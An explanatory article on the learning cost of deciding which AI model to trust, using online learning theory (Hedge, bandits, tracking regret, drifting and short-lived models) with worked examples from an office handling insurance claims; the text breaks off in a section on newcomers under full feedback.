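# The cost of learning which AI systems to trust while models change quickly

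## What does it cost to learn which AI system to trust?

An office that wants AI help with its daily work, such as drafting replies to insurance claims, can choose among many models but knows little about how well any of them would handle its own claims. Published test scores help somewhat, but they come from other people's tasks. The office mostly has to find out by handing over work and checking the results, and some of that work will go to a model that does it badly. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026) describes how language models multiply so fast that users struggle to keep track of them and pick the best one for their needs.

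Online learning, a branch of machine learning theory, studies problems like this one, in which someone acts, sees a result and acts again. A model's *track record* is the set of graded results from its past work that people use to decide how much to rely on it. The *learning cost* is the performance the office loses while it finds out which system to rely on. Its formal measure is *regret*, the total score of the best single choice for the whole run minus the score the office actually obtained. The office can identify that best choice only afterwards. If the best of eight models would have handled 92 of 100 claims correctly and the office, switching between models, handled 84 correctly, its regret is 8. Theorists often count losses instead of scores, which gives the same regret (16 failures minus 8).

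The size of the regret depends heavily on what the office sees after each task. With *full feedback*, it sees how every candidate would have done. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the stock market as the classic example, since an investor can see the prices of all shares, including those they don't own. With *partial feedback*, the office sees only the result of the candidate it used. Seldin's example is a doctor who gives a patient one treatment and never learns what the alternatives would have done. The literature calls this a *bandit* problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, because a gambler facing a row of machines learns only about the one they play.

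Offices that use AI are usually in the doctor's position. *Reward-Based Online LLM Routing via NeuralUCB* (2026) points out that a deployed system typically calls one model per query, so nobody sees what the others would have answered. The office can get full feedback by running all eight models on every claim and grading all eight replies. Often, even a single reply goes ungraded. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026), which studies how to send each prompt to the right model, assumes that users generally do not evaluate the answers they get. Grading by people or by a stronger model is expensive enough to need a budget.

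### Two decisions and two errors

An office has to decide whether to give a task to a model at all, as well as which model to use, because the best of eight models may still be worse than the office's own staff. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied both decisions in a trivia tournament. Twenty-three experienced players, in nine teams, drafted AI teammates from a pool of 16 agents that they knew only by nickname. The agents' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%, and the teams had to learn from play which ones were more accurate. On the quick-fire questions, a team also had to decide whether to let its agent answer unsupervised or mute it for the rest of the game.

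Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their agents on, and they got 79% of the gain that a player with perfect foresight could have made. But only 9% of mutings came at the best moment, and 73% came too late, when the agent might already have lost the team points. Perfect foresight is a harsh standard, because the evidence for muting an agent is largely the mistakes it has already made, and a team has to see some of them before it has a reason to mute. Part of the delay was therefore time spent learning whether to trust the agent.

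Teams can trust an agent too much, by muting it too late, or too little, by muting it too early or passing over a correct suggestion. Researchers call these errors over-reliance and under-reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as accepting incorrect AI advice and rejecting correct advice. On the tournament's slower questions, where teams saw the agents' suggestions before settling on an answer, Gor and colleagues found more under-reliance than over-reliance. Teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from a correct suggestion, while wrong suggestions misled them in 1.7% of cases.

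Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found both errors at much higher rates. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in only 9.7%, so they followed wrong advice in roughly 15%. They judged about 64% of the cars correctly. Always accepting the AI's verdict would have scored 75%, so their regret was at least 11 per hundred cars.

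In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to an AI that was usually wrong nearly eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgement. When no money was at stake, people with AI answered more questions than people without it and got fewer right.

The mistake of trusting a bad model is also easier to notice than the mistake of refusing a good one. An office that trusts a bad model gets bad replies, and if it grades them, it will correct its mistake as the record grows. If it refuses a good model, it gets no replies from it, so the mistake can last indefinitely without any evidence that the refusal was wrong. As Seldin remarks about partial feedback in general, a learner gets no data from an action it never tries.

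### How the Hedge algorithm works

Theorists have nearly solved the easier case, full feedback. Hedge is a rule for dividing trust among N advisers of unknown quality, which here are N models. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (Lu and Zhang, 2019) traces the underlying method to work from the early 1990s and the Hedge version to Freund and Schapire in 1997.

1. Give every adviser the same weight, 1/N.
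2. When a task arrives, pick an adviser at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and use its answer.
3. Grade the answers of all N advisers, each with a loss between 0 (no fault) and 1 (complete failure).
4. Multiply each adviser's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η, the learning rate, is a fixed positive number. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and go back to step 2.

With eight models and 100 tasks, the best setting for η is about 0.41 (the formula comes below), so a complete failure cuts a model's weight to about two thirds of what it was. Suppose all eight start at 12.5% and three fail on the first claim. After rescaling, those three have 9.5% each and the other five have 14.3% each. One failure matters little, but the effect compounds. A model with ten more failures than the leader has about one sixtieth of the leader's weight, so the office almost never uses it.

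Step 2 draws a model at random because always using the one with the best record so far fails badly on some sequences of tasks. Suppose two models fail on alternate claims, in a pattern where whichever is ahead fails next. Each model fails on about half the claims, but an office that always uses the leader fails on nearly all of them. The random draw protects against such sequences, whatever produces them.

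The guarantee comes from tracking the total weight without the rescaling. Start every weight at 1, so that the total is N. If the best adviser's losses add up to L, its weight ends at e^(−ηL), and the total cannot be smaller than that. Meanwhile each task shrinks the total. By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, one task multiplies it by at most e^(−η × expected loss + η²/8), where the expected loss is the office's own average loss under the current weights. Combining these facts, taking logarithms and dividing by η gives, for T tasks:

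expected regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

A higher learning rate lowers the first term, which is the loss from starting out ignorant, but raises the second, which is the loss from overreacting to single results. The two terms are equal at η = √(8 ln N / T), where their sum is √(T ln N / 2).

Antos, Bartók and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games*, set this bound beside the corresponding one for partial feedback, which is of order √(NT), meaning that it has that size up to a constant factor. For eight models the figures are:

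| Tasks | Full feedback, √(T ln N / 2) | Partial feedback, √(NT), constant dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 (10% per task) | 28 (28% per task) |
| 10,000 | 102 (1.0% per task) | 283 (2.8% per task) |

Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, prove that the best strategy's worst-case regret under partial feedback is at most √(2NT). Including the missing constant from this bound would raise 28% and 2.8% to 40% and 4%. With either kind of feedback, a hundred times as many tasks cuts the regret per task to a tenth. Going from 8 models to 64 nearly triples the partial-feedback bound but raises the full-feedback bound by only about 41%, because the latter depends on N only through its logarithm.

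### Why partial feedback costs more

The usual way to run Hedge on partial feedback is an algorithm called EXP3, which fills in the results that nobody saw. The office divides the loss it did see by the probability with which it had picked that model, and enters zero for all the others. A failure by a model with a one-in-eight chance of selection thus counts as a loss of 8. On average the entries equal the true losses, but they vary far more, and Seldin shows that the extra noise multiplies the bound by √N. No method can avoid most of this increase. With T tasks spread over N models, each model gets about T/N trials. In Seldin's lower-bound argument, one model is better than the rest by an amount of order √(N/T), which is too little to detect in so few trials.

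Leaving work ungraded makes it even harder to learn which system to trust. In the analysis by Wei and colleagues, if an office grades only m of its T results, the bound is √(T/m) times as large as it would be if the office graded everything. Grading one result in a hundred therefore makes the bound ten times as large.

An office deciding whether to delegate work to an AI often already knows how well its staff do that work. Seldin sets a similar problem as an exercise, in which a shop can offer either an established product with known sales or a new one with unknown sales. The staff correspond to the established product and the AI to the new one. If the AI is better, a good strategy keeps total regret below a constant, however long the work goes on. If the AI is worse, regret grows with the logarithm of the number of tasks, because only work given to the AI produces evidence about it, and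 an office that has stopped using the AI must try it again now and then to check that the early results were not just bad luck.

Checking also involves a loss. Antos and colleagues give the example of an orchard that can find out whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it, after which it cannot sell the apple. Regret there is still of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. In another of their examples, someone sorting email can ask for the correct label, but each request adds as much to the loss as an error does, whatever the answer. Regret then grows like T^(2/3). Over 10,000 tasks, ignoring constants, average regret per task is about 4.6% in the email case and 1% in the orchard case. An office that audits AI replies by having staff redo them from scratch is close to the email case. An office that never checks replies learns nothing about their quality, and where no available action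 reveals anything, regret can grow in proportion to T.

### Worst cases and ordinary ones

All these bounds describe the worst case and are not predictions. For example, in the construction used to prove the lower limit for full feedback, every adviser is a fair coin. No strategy or adviser can expect fewer than 50 failures in 100 tasks, but the luckiest of eight advisers will on average fail only about 43 times. The regret of roughly 7 comes entirely from luck that is visible only in hindsight, so an office in that position could not have expected to avoid it with a better strategy.

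If we compare models by their average accuracy rather than by lucky runs, the expected number of extra mistakes is at most the gap in accuracy between the best and worst models times the number of tasks. If all eight models get between 85% and 90% of claims right, even choosing blindly forever leads to at most 5 extra mistakes per hundred claims on average. The bounds of 10% and 28% at 100 tasks are higher than this, so they add no information.

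Learning which model to trust is easier still when the models' quality is stable. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) calls the √T bound pessimistic in many cases, and notes that following the leader can achieve constant regret in easier ones. Seldin has students prove this for full feedback. If two models' success rates differ by five percentage points, the bound is about 40 extra failures in total, however many tasks there are. Under partial feedback, the total grows with T, but only logarithmically. The square-root bounds therefore matter most when the office has no reason to assume that quality is stable, or when the models are too close to tell apart in the time available.

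### Telling a 90% model from an 85% one

Suppose the office wants to know how many graded tasks it needs to tell apart two models, one that gets 90% of claims right and one that gets 85%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the variance of a right-or-wrong score with success rate p as p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the better model and 0.1275 for the weaker one. If each model handles n separate claims, the observed difference between their averages has variance 0.2175/n and standard error √(0.2175/n).

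The office now has to choose how often it is willing to be wrong. At 95% confidence, it declares a difference only when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, so that two equal models fool it one time in twenty. For 80% power, meaning that it detects the real five-point gap four times out of five, the true gap must lie a further 0.84 standard errors above that threshold. Hence 0.05 = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(0.2175/n), and

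n = 2.80² × 0.2175 / 0.05² ≈ 680

That is 680 graded tasks per model, or 1,360 for the pair. The number grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so distinguishing a 90% model from an 88% one takes about 3,800 tasks per model. *evalci* (2026) likewise warns that a two-point gap on a benchmark of a few thousand items is often within the noise.

Giving both models the same claims reduces the number of claims needed, since some claims are hard for every model and taking the difference between the two models' scores cancels that noise. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, a value Miller uses for illustration, about 350 shared claims are enough, though the office still grades about 700 replies, two for each claim. Handling different kinds of work raises the number needed. Wei and colleagues cite a dataset in which GPT-4 judged the answers of six older models, and the strongest of them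 won only 32% of the time. If the best model for injury claims is not the best for car claims, each kind of claim needs its own record.

If the office splits 1,360 real claims evenly for the 680-task test, the weaker model handles 680 of them and produces about 34 failures that the better one would have avoided. Tossing a coin and giving one model all 1,360 claims would produce the same 34 extra failures on average, without giving the office evidence about which model is better. The main expense of the test is grading. A cautious office might also stop earlier, because it can keep avoidable failures low without proof of which is better. If two models are so close that 680 tasks cannot separate them, picking the wrong one adds few failures per task.

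### What the bounds assume

The grades have to be accurate. If the office's grader marks 5% of replies wrongly, in either direction, the 90% model appears to score 86% and the 85% model 81.5%. The gap shrinks while the noise grows, so the number of tasks needed per model rises from 680 to about 1,050. The grades also have to be prompt, because a claim reply that looks fine today may lead to a complaint in three months, and until then the office goes on choosing models with weights that don't reflect the problem.

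Hedge's guarantee requires losses to stay between 0 and 1, a range it uses through Hoeffding's lemma, so it does not cover a model whose rare failures do a thousand times as much damage as its ordinary ones. Lu and Zhang observe that regret against the best single adviser is meaningful only where one adviser performs well over the whole period, and not where the ranking keeps changing. Finally, the set of candidates is fixed, so the same eight models stay on the office's list from the first task to the ten-thousandth, and each remains the system that produced its record.

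## How does the cost grow when the best model keeps changing?

The models' performance on the office's work can change even if the list of models stays the same. A provider may update a model without renaming it, or a hailstorm may bring in claims that another model handles better. Learning theorists call such change *nonstationarity*, and it makes regret against the best single model too easy a standard. Suppose model A gets 95% of claims right in the first half of the year and 75% in the second, while model B does the opposite. Each averages 85%, so an office that uses A all year has no regret against the best single model. The office would have got 95% right by switching to B at mid-year.

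*Tracking regret*, as Lu and Zhang define it, compares the office with the best schedule of models that has at most S stretches, each assigned to one model. With S = 1, it is the same as ordinary regret. With S = 2, the office that stayed with A has a tracking regret of 10 per hundred claims.

S, the number of switches, has to stay well below the number of tasks. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (György, Linder and Lugosi, 2018) notes that no method can always match a schedule that may switch at every step. If all eight models answer by independent, fair coin flips, such a schedule can pick a model that is right for each claim unless all eight are wrong, which happens about once in 256 claims. The office will be wrong on about half its claims whatever it does.

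### Why an all-time average reacts late

Suppose the office grades every model on every claim and always uses the one with the best average so far. Model A gets 90% right for 5,000 claims and model B gets 85%, so A builds up a lead of about 250 correct replies. Then A drops to 70% and starts losing 15 correct replies per hundred claims to B. A's all-time average stays higher until the lead is gone, so the office keeps using A for about 1,670 more claims and has about 250 more failures than it would have had with B. If A had stayed at 90% for 50,000 claims before dropping, the delay and the number of extra failures would both have been ten times as large.

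Hedge has the same problem because its weights depend only on each model's total losses. B returns to equal weight with A after the same 1,670 claims.

Garivier and Moulines (2008) simulated this delay under partial feedback in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*. They ran 10,000 tasks with three options, which succeeded 50%, 30% and 40% of the time, except that the third succeeded 90% of the time between tasks 3,000 and 5,000. One of the rules they tested, UCB-1, uses the option with the highest average plus a margin for uncertainty, which shrinks as results for that option accumulate. It found the improvement quickly because it had few results for the third option and so gave it a wide margin. After the third option fell back to 40%, UCB-1 took a very long time to return to the first. If it used the third option for all 2,000 good tasks, it collected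 about 1,800 successes, enough to keep that option's average above 50% for another 8,000 tasks, when only 5,000 remained.

### Three ways to forget

*Fixed Share* adds one step to Hedge. After each update, every model gives up a small fraction α of its weight, and the rule divides the total equally among all K models (the number written N above). No weight can then fall below α/K. Robinson and Herbster (2021), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory*, write the step as

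new weight = (1 − α) × Hedge weight + α/K

With five models and α = 0.1%, the floor is 0.02%, about one five-thousandth of the largest weight a leader can have. At a learning rate of 0.1, a model at the floor matches the leader's weight once it has failed about 85 fewer times than the leader since the change, no matter how long the leader's earlier record was. In the example, B would therefore catch up within about 570 claims instead of 1,670.

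A *sliding window* keeps only the last τ results. With a window of 1,000 claims, A's average falls below B's about 250 claims after the change, and the office suffers about 38 avoidable failures instead of 250. *Discounting* gradually reduces the weight of old results by cutting each result's weight by a fixed share with every new task. At a discount factor of 0.999, a result keeps 37% of its original weight after 1,000 tasks and under 1% after 5,000. The discounted average would put B ahead after about 290 claims. *BALLAD* (Verma, Anand and Ranu, 2026) uses a sliding window to choose between language models for this reason.

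Fixed Share treats a model that used to be the best like any other, which wastes information if the best model keeps coming from the same small group. Robinson and Herbster study rules that move some weight back towards models that did well in the past. In their regret bounds, a switch to a new model adds a term that grows with the logarithm of the total number of models, while a return to an earlier best model adds one that grows with the logarithm of the size of the small group. The reduction in the bound can be large with 500,000 candidates, the number in their illustration, but it is small with five.

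### What forgetting costs when nothing has changed

A short window reacts quickly because it holds few results, but this also makes it noisy. If A stays at 90% and B at 85%, as before, and their results are independent, the difference between their averages over 100 claims has a standard error of 4.7 points, nearly as large as the true gap. B looks better about 14% of the time, so an office that follows the window loses about 0.7 correct replies per hundred claims, or about 35 over 5,000 claims. With a window of 1,000, the loss is negligible.

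When A's performance does drop to 70%, the 100-claim window detects this after about 25 claims, which prevents about 34 failures compared with the longer window. So the two windows do about equally well if A's performance changes about once in 5,000 claims, and the shorter one does better if it changes more often.

Forgetting is more expensive under partial feedback, because an office that no longer uses a model gets no new results to replace the ones it drops. It has to keep testing models that it already knew to be worse. For a window of τ tasks, Garivier and Moulines bound the number of times the office uses any one inferior model by two main terms:

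C × (T log τ)/τ + τ × (number of changes)

Here T is the number of tasks and C depends on how far the model is behind. The first term comes from retesting, and the second from relying on outdated results after each change. For 100,000 tasks and nine changes, a window of about 715 tasks balances the two. If no change comes, the best window is the whole record, and the number of inferior choices grows only with log T. Judging by the two bounds and ignoring constants, an office that kept the 715-task window in that case would make about 80 times as many inferior choices as necessary.

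Retesting less often is dangerous too. Garivier and Moulines prove that, if another option may become the best for a while, a rule's regret is at least of order T divided by its regret when nothing changes. UCB-1 has a regret of order log T when nothing changes, so its regret can reach order T/log T when there is a change. No rule can keep both regrets below order √T. An office that cannot rule out a change therefore cannot avoid some testing that seems wasteful.

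### How regret grows with the number of changes

For full feedback, Lu and Zhang give the tracking regret of Fixed Share as at most of order

√(S T log(KT/S))

where T is the number of tasks, K the number of models and S the number of stretches with different best models. The formula follows from the Hedge bound if we treat every possible schedule as an adviser in its own right. György and colleagues call these schedules "meta experts". With five models, 100,000 tasks and ten stretches, there are more than 10^45 of them. The Hedge bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number, so it is about eight times the bound for five models that never change places. Nobody could run Hedge on 10^45 advisers, but Fixed Share achieves a regret of the same order with five weights.

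The office can get this bound only if it knows roughly how many changes to expect. György and colleagues give a bound of order √(S T log T) for methods that use this number and S√(T log T) for methods that don't. With ten stretches, the second bound is about three times as large.

Under partial feedback, the order is √(KST) with logarithms dropped. Each stretch is a new learning problem with T/S tasks, so its regret is of order √(KT/S), and S such stretches add up to √(KST). For five models and 100,000 tasks, without constants or logarithms:

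| Stretches (S) | Tasks per stretch | Regret, √(KST) | Regret per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 707 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 2,236 | 2.2% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 7,071 | 7.1% |

The regret per task is √(K/(T/S)), so it depends only on the number of models, K, and the length of a stretch, T/S. If the best model changes every 1,000 tasks, running for longer doesn't lower the regret per task, as it would in a stable setting, because the best model has to be identified again in each stretch.

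These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors. Garivier and Moulines quote a bound that includes them for EXP3.S, which adds weight sharing to EXP3. For ten stretches, that bound is about 20% per task instead of 2.2%. Both figures are still worst cases.

S counts only changes in which model is best, so it does not increase when an office's fourth-best model drops to fifth. Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, note that work from 2002 already achieved a regret bound based on this count, although several later bounds count every change in any option. *Discounted Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2023) lists a 2019 algorithm, ADSWITCH, that achieves regret of the same order in the number of changes without knowing that number in advance.

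### Gradual drift

Counting changes works badly when performance drifts, because two nearly equal models may swap ranks hundreds of times with little effect. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, measure total movement instead. They take the largest change in any model's expected score from each task to the next and add up these changes over all tasks. The sum, V, may come from slow drift, sudden jumps or both. Twenty jumps of five percentage points each give V = 1.

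The best achievable regret is then of order V^(1/3) T^(2/3) for a fixed number of models K, or (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3) with the dependence on K included. Eight times as much drift doubles the regret. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) explains the lower limit with a run in which one model is better than the rest, the rest are equal, and the best model changes at regular intervals. For K = 5, T = 100,000 and V = 1, the worst such run has about 27 stretches of 3,700 tasks. In each stretch, the best model leads by about 3.7 percentage points, so little that the office can barely identify it before the next change. Ignoring constant factors, the regret is about 3.7% per task.

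If the office knows a limit on how far scores can drift, it can permanently drop weak models. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) proves that if scores have no random noise and no model's score can move by more than V in total, a model that starts more than 2V behind the leader can never become the best. With a limit of two percentage points, the office could stop testing any model that starts more than four points behind.

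### Predictable changes and the entropy rate

S and V are the same whether or not the office can predict the changes. If A is always better on weekdays and B at weekends, the best model changes about a hundred times a year, but an office that knows the pattern always knows which model to use. Min and Russo account for this predictability with *entropy*, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. The *entropy rate* H of the best choice is the average uncertainty about which model is best for each new task, for someone who knows which models were best for all the earlier tasks. It is zero for the weekday pattern and high when the best model changes often and at random.

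Their bound applies to Thompson sampling, a rule that uses each model with the probability that it is currently the best, given the results so far. For K models under partial feedback,

regret per task ≤ σ √(2KH)

where σ measures the noise in the scores and is at most ½ for scores between 0 and 1. With full feedback, K drops out and the bound is σ√(2H).

In the proof, Min and Russo divide the square of the expected regret on a task by the information that the task provides about the best choices. For Thompson sampling under partial feedback, this ratio is never more than 2σ²K. The total information the office can gain about the best choices cannot exceed their total entropy, which is H per task. Together, these two limits bound the total regret.

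Suppose the best of five models changes at random, on average once every 10,000 tasks, and each of the other four is equally likely to replace it. Then H is about 0.0012 and the bound is 5.4% per task, with all constants included. If the best model changes once every 1,000 tasks on average, the bound is 15%. Min and Russo also construct problems in which no method can beat the bound by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

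The bound assumes that the office knows the statistical pattern of the changes, such as how often they happen, but not when the next one will come. A company that has run thousands of similar tests may be able to estimate that pattern, but an office with one year of claims mostly has to guess.

### When all models improve together

The entropy rate depends only on which model is best, so changes that affect all models equally leave it unchanged. Min and Russo tested this in a simulation with two options. Each option's score was the sum of a part shared by both options, a separate part, and random noise. They varied how quickly each part changed and ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 tasks for every setting.

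In one example run, the common part changed on a time scale of about 10 tasks and the separate parts on a time scale of about 50. The scores of both options swung widely, but the better option changed only five times in 1,000 tasks. Across all settings, regret depended on the speed of the separate changes and hardly at all on the speed of the common ones. This held both for Thompson sampling, which was given a full description of how the scores varied, and for simpler rules with sliding windows. The simpler rules did well when the window roughly matched the time scale of the separate changes.

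Min and Russo's version of the drift bound also excludes changes shared by all models. It measures drift as the change in how far each model is behind the best. If all five models improve by ten points together, the drift is zero, and choosing between them gets no harder.

An office can still mistake an improvement in all models for a difference between them if it tests them at different times. Suppose model A scores 85% in January, all models gain five points in February, and model B then scores 87%. B looks better, although A would now score 90%. Testing both models in the same period avoids this error.

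An improvement shared by all models can change the choice between a model and a person, even if it doesn't change which model is best. Suppose the staff get 90% of claims right, and the two best models get 85% and 80%. If both models gain ten points, their order stays the same, but the better one goes from five points behind the staff to five points ahead. An office that was right to keep the work with its staff would now do better with that model, but if it has stopped using models altogether, it has no results that would show this.

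Zhang works out how much checking such a situation calls for in a simplified case, where at most one option improves, at most once, and a single graded task is enough to reveal it. Suppose the office has 100,000 claims and checks one model on claims that it picks at random:

| Checks if nothing changes | Failures caused by checking | Average wait to notice an improvement | Failures caused by waiting |
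|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never notices | Up to 5,000 |
| 20 | 1 | 5,000 claims | 250 |
| 316 | 16 | 316 claims | 16 |

Checking about one claim in 316 balances the two kinds of loss, and Zhang proves that no strategy can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor. Real replies are either right or wrong, so one good reply is weak evidence, and the office would need well over a hundred graded replies to confirm a five-point advantage over its staff. Even so, the table shows that never checking can lead to thousands of extra failures, while twenty checks that find nothing lead to only one.

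### Aiming for "good enough"

If the best model changes fast enough, trying to follow it is futile. With five models and a random change every 20 tasks on average, Min and Russo's bound is about 82% per task, which is too high to be informative. Thompson sampling can also do harm here, because it keeps testing models to find the current best one, which has changed by the time the tests identify it.

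Min and Russo propose a less ambitious target, which they call *satisficing*, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on a satisfactory option. The office follows a schedule that is nearly as good as the best one but easier to learn. For example, the schedule might stay with a model until it falls more than D behind the best, then switch to the new leader. The office's regret per task is then at most D plus the regret of learning this simpler schedule. Min and Russo show that such a schedule switches at most 2V/D times. With V = 1 and D set to five points, it switches at most 40 times, even if the best model changes thousands of times.

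With a larger tolerance, the office has less to learn but accepts a larger permanent loss. When the drift V is known, the best compromise is a tolerance of order (KV/T)^(1/3), which is about 3.7 points in the earlier example with V = 1. This choice gives the drift bound again. If two models swap places every few claims but are never more than two points apart, a schedule with a tolerance of two points never switches. The office can use either model and lose at most two correct replies per hundred claims.

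A learner can also aim for the model with the best long-run average. Min and Russo consider options whose scores combine a fixed level with rapid fluctuations. As the fluctuations get faster, they become indistinguishable from random noise. Ordinary Thompson sampling keeps exploring to track them, while the satisficing version treats them as noise and learns which option has the highest fixed level. The problem is then the same as the stable one, and the all-time average is the right record to use.

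## What happens when every new model arrives without a record?

So far the list of models has stayed the same, even when their quality changed. In practice, developers keep releasing new models and withdrawing old ones. Once a model is withdrawn, most of what the office learned about it is no longer useful, and the replacement starts with no graded results on the office's claims.

Chakrabarti, Kumar and colleagues (2008), in *Mortal Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied this problem in online advertising, where a website chooses among ads that constantly appear and expire. In their model, an option's quality stays the same while it exists. After each task, it disappears with probability p and a new option replaces it, so an option lasts L = 1/p tasks on average. The office knows how quality varies among new options but not how good a particular one is, and it can always find one it hasn't tried.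 Regret per task is the gap in quality between the best option available at the time and the one the office used, averaged over a long run of tasks.

### When to keep a newcomer

Suppose that a single task reveals exactly how good a model is. The office can then follow a rule that Chakrabarti and colleagues call DETOPT:

1. Try a new model on one task.
2. If its quality is above a threshold µ, use it for every task until it disappears.
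3. If its quality is below µ, or once it has disappeared, go back to step 1.

The office's average score per task is then

Γ(µ) = (q_all + s × (L − 1) × q_kept) / (1 + s × (L − 1))

where q_all is the average quality of all newcomers, s is the share of newcomers that pass the threshold µ, and q_kept is the average quality of those that pass. The numerator is the total score that the office can expect from each newcomer it tries. The first task brings q_all on average, and if the newcomer passes, the office uses it for another L − 1 tasks. The denominator is the number of tasks this takes.

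Chakrabarti and colleagues prove that no method can do better in the long run than the largest value of Γ, and that DETOPT reaches it with the right threshold. The office uses too many tasks searching if the threshold is too high, and settles for mediocre models if it is too low. When quality varies continuously, setting the derivative of Γ to zero gives µ = Γ(µ), so the best threshold equals the best achievable average. The office should therefore keep a newcomer if it is better than the average the office would get by continuing to search.

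If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best threshold and the best average are both (1 − √p)/(1 − p). For a lifetime of 100 tasks, this is 0.91. On average, the office rejects ten newcomers with an average quality of 0.455, then finds one with an expected quality of 0.955 and uses it for 100 tasks. Its total score over those 110 tasks is about 100, which is 10 points less than a perfect model would score. About 5.5 of those points are lost on the rejected newcomers and 4.5 on the imperfect model it keeps.

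Models that an office would seriously consider differ much less than this. The last column of the table shows how far the office's average falls below 95% if the models' quality is spread evenly between 80% and 95%.

| Average lifetime (tasks) | Best average, quality from 0 to 1 | Newcomers rejected for each one kept | Shortfall, quality from 80% to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.91 | 10 | 1.4 points |
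| 1,000 | 0.97 | 32 | 0.5 points |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.15 points |

If the list of models never changes, the office has to find a good one only once, so its loss per task shrinks towards zero as it does more work. When models can disappear, it has to search again each time it loses the one it was using, and the loss per task stays the same however many years it keeps working. The size of that loss is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of a model's lifetime, so models that last a hundred times as long cut it to about a tenth.

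The loss is larger when good newcomers are rare. Suppose that one newcomer in a hundred gets everything right, the others get 80% right, and models last 100 tasks on average. The office needs about 100 tasks to find a perfect model and can then use it for about 100 tasks, so it averages 90%. (The paper prints a lower ceiling for this case, equivalent to 80.2%, but DETOPT exceeds it.)

### Noisy trials and expiry dates

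A real reply to a claim is usually either right or wrong, so one task is weak evidence of a model's quality. For this case, Chakrabarti and colleagues propose trying each new model on n tasks and keeping it if its success rate is above the threshold. A variant stops the trial as soon as the model can no longer pass. With a 20-task trial and a threshold of 0.91, a model needs 19 successes, so its second failure ends the trial. A model that is right half the time lasts about four tasks. But a model that is right 95% of the time still has about a one in four chance of failing the trial, after which the office never uses it again.

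A longer trial would make this mistake rarer but use up more of the model's lifetime. Telling a 90% model from an 85% one took 680 graded tasks per model, which is most of a 1,000-task lifetime.

Chakrabarti and colleagues simulated noisy trials with 1,000 options that lasted, on average, from 100 to 100,000 tasks. UCB-1, which works well on a fixed list, did about as badly as choosing at random because it spent nearly all its time trying out options. It did far better when limited to a small random subset, typically between 4 and 40 options. The trial with early stopping was among the best methods. The methods ranked the same when most options were poor, and when the options' quality followed the click rates of about 300 real ads. An office choosing among hundreds of models should therefore ignore most of them.

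Sometimes the provider announces in advance when a model will disappear. *Reducing Exploration of Dying Arms in Mortal Bandits* (Tracà, Rudin and Yan, 2019) adapts two standard methods to use such dates. One tries only options with a long remaining life, such as the top 30%. The other reduces its bonus for uncertainty as an option's end approaches. In tests on click records from Yahoo news articles, both changes increased the final reward. The reason is that a long trial can use up most of the gain from a short-lived option. If a model is five points better than the office's current one but will handle only 200 more claims, it can prevent only about ten failures, including any prevented during the trial.

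### When a new option arrives with every task

Newcomers can make learning impossible even if no option ever disappears. In *Ballooning Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ghalme, Dhamal and colleagues (2020) consider a question-and-answer website that has to decide which answer to show at the top while users keep posting new ones. If a new answer arrives with every visitor and each is slightly worse than the one before, the bandit algorithm UCB-1 never shows the first answer, the best, a second time, because it tries every new answer once.

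Other methods can avoid that trap, but Ghalme and colleagues prove that none can succeed in general. In their construction, one new option arrives with each of T tasks. The best option succeeds with probability ½ + ε, all the others succeed with probability ½, and the best one is equally likely to arrive at any time. It is available for half the tasks on average, so an office that ignores all new options has a regret of about εT/2. With 10,000 tasks and a five-point advantage, that is about 250 extra failures. Testing new options hardly helps, because each test takes a number of tasks that grows with log T. The office can test only a small fraction of the options, so it probably misses the best one. As T grows, Ghalme and colleagues' lower bound on regret approaches εT/2, the same regret as never testing.

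If the best option tends to arrive early, the office can learn from the early arrivals and ignore the rest. When the probability that the best option arrives after time t falls exponentially with t, Ghalme and colleagues achieve regret of order √(T log T). They consider this assumption realistic for question-and-answer sites, where high-reputation users tend to post early.

Later AI models are usually better, so a rule that ignores them would do badly. If every new model were better than the last, the office could always use the newest one without testing it. The problem is hard when new models are only occasionally better and nothing shows in advance which ones are. AI models also arrive far less often than once per task. If twelve new models arrive over 100,000 claims, the office has more than 8,000 claims per model, enough for a thorough test.

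### Newcomers under full feedback

Newcomers cause much less regret when the office can see how all of them would have done. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (Mourtada and Maillard, 2017) extends a method closely related to Hedge so that new advisers can join at any time. The method takes a weighted average of the advisers' forecasts, such as their estimates of the probability that a claim is fraudulent, instead of picking one adviser.

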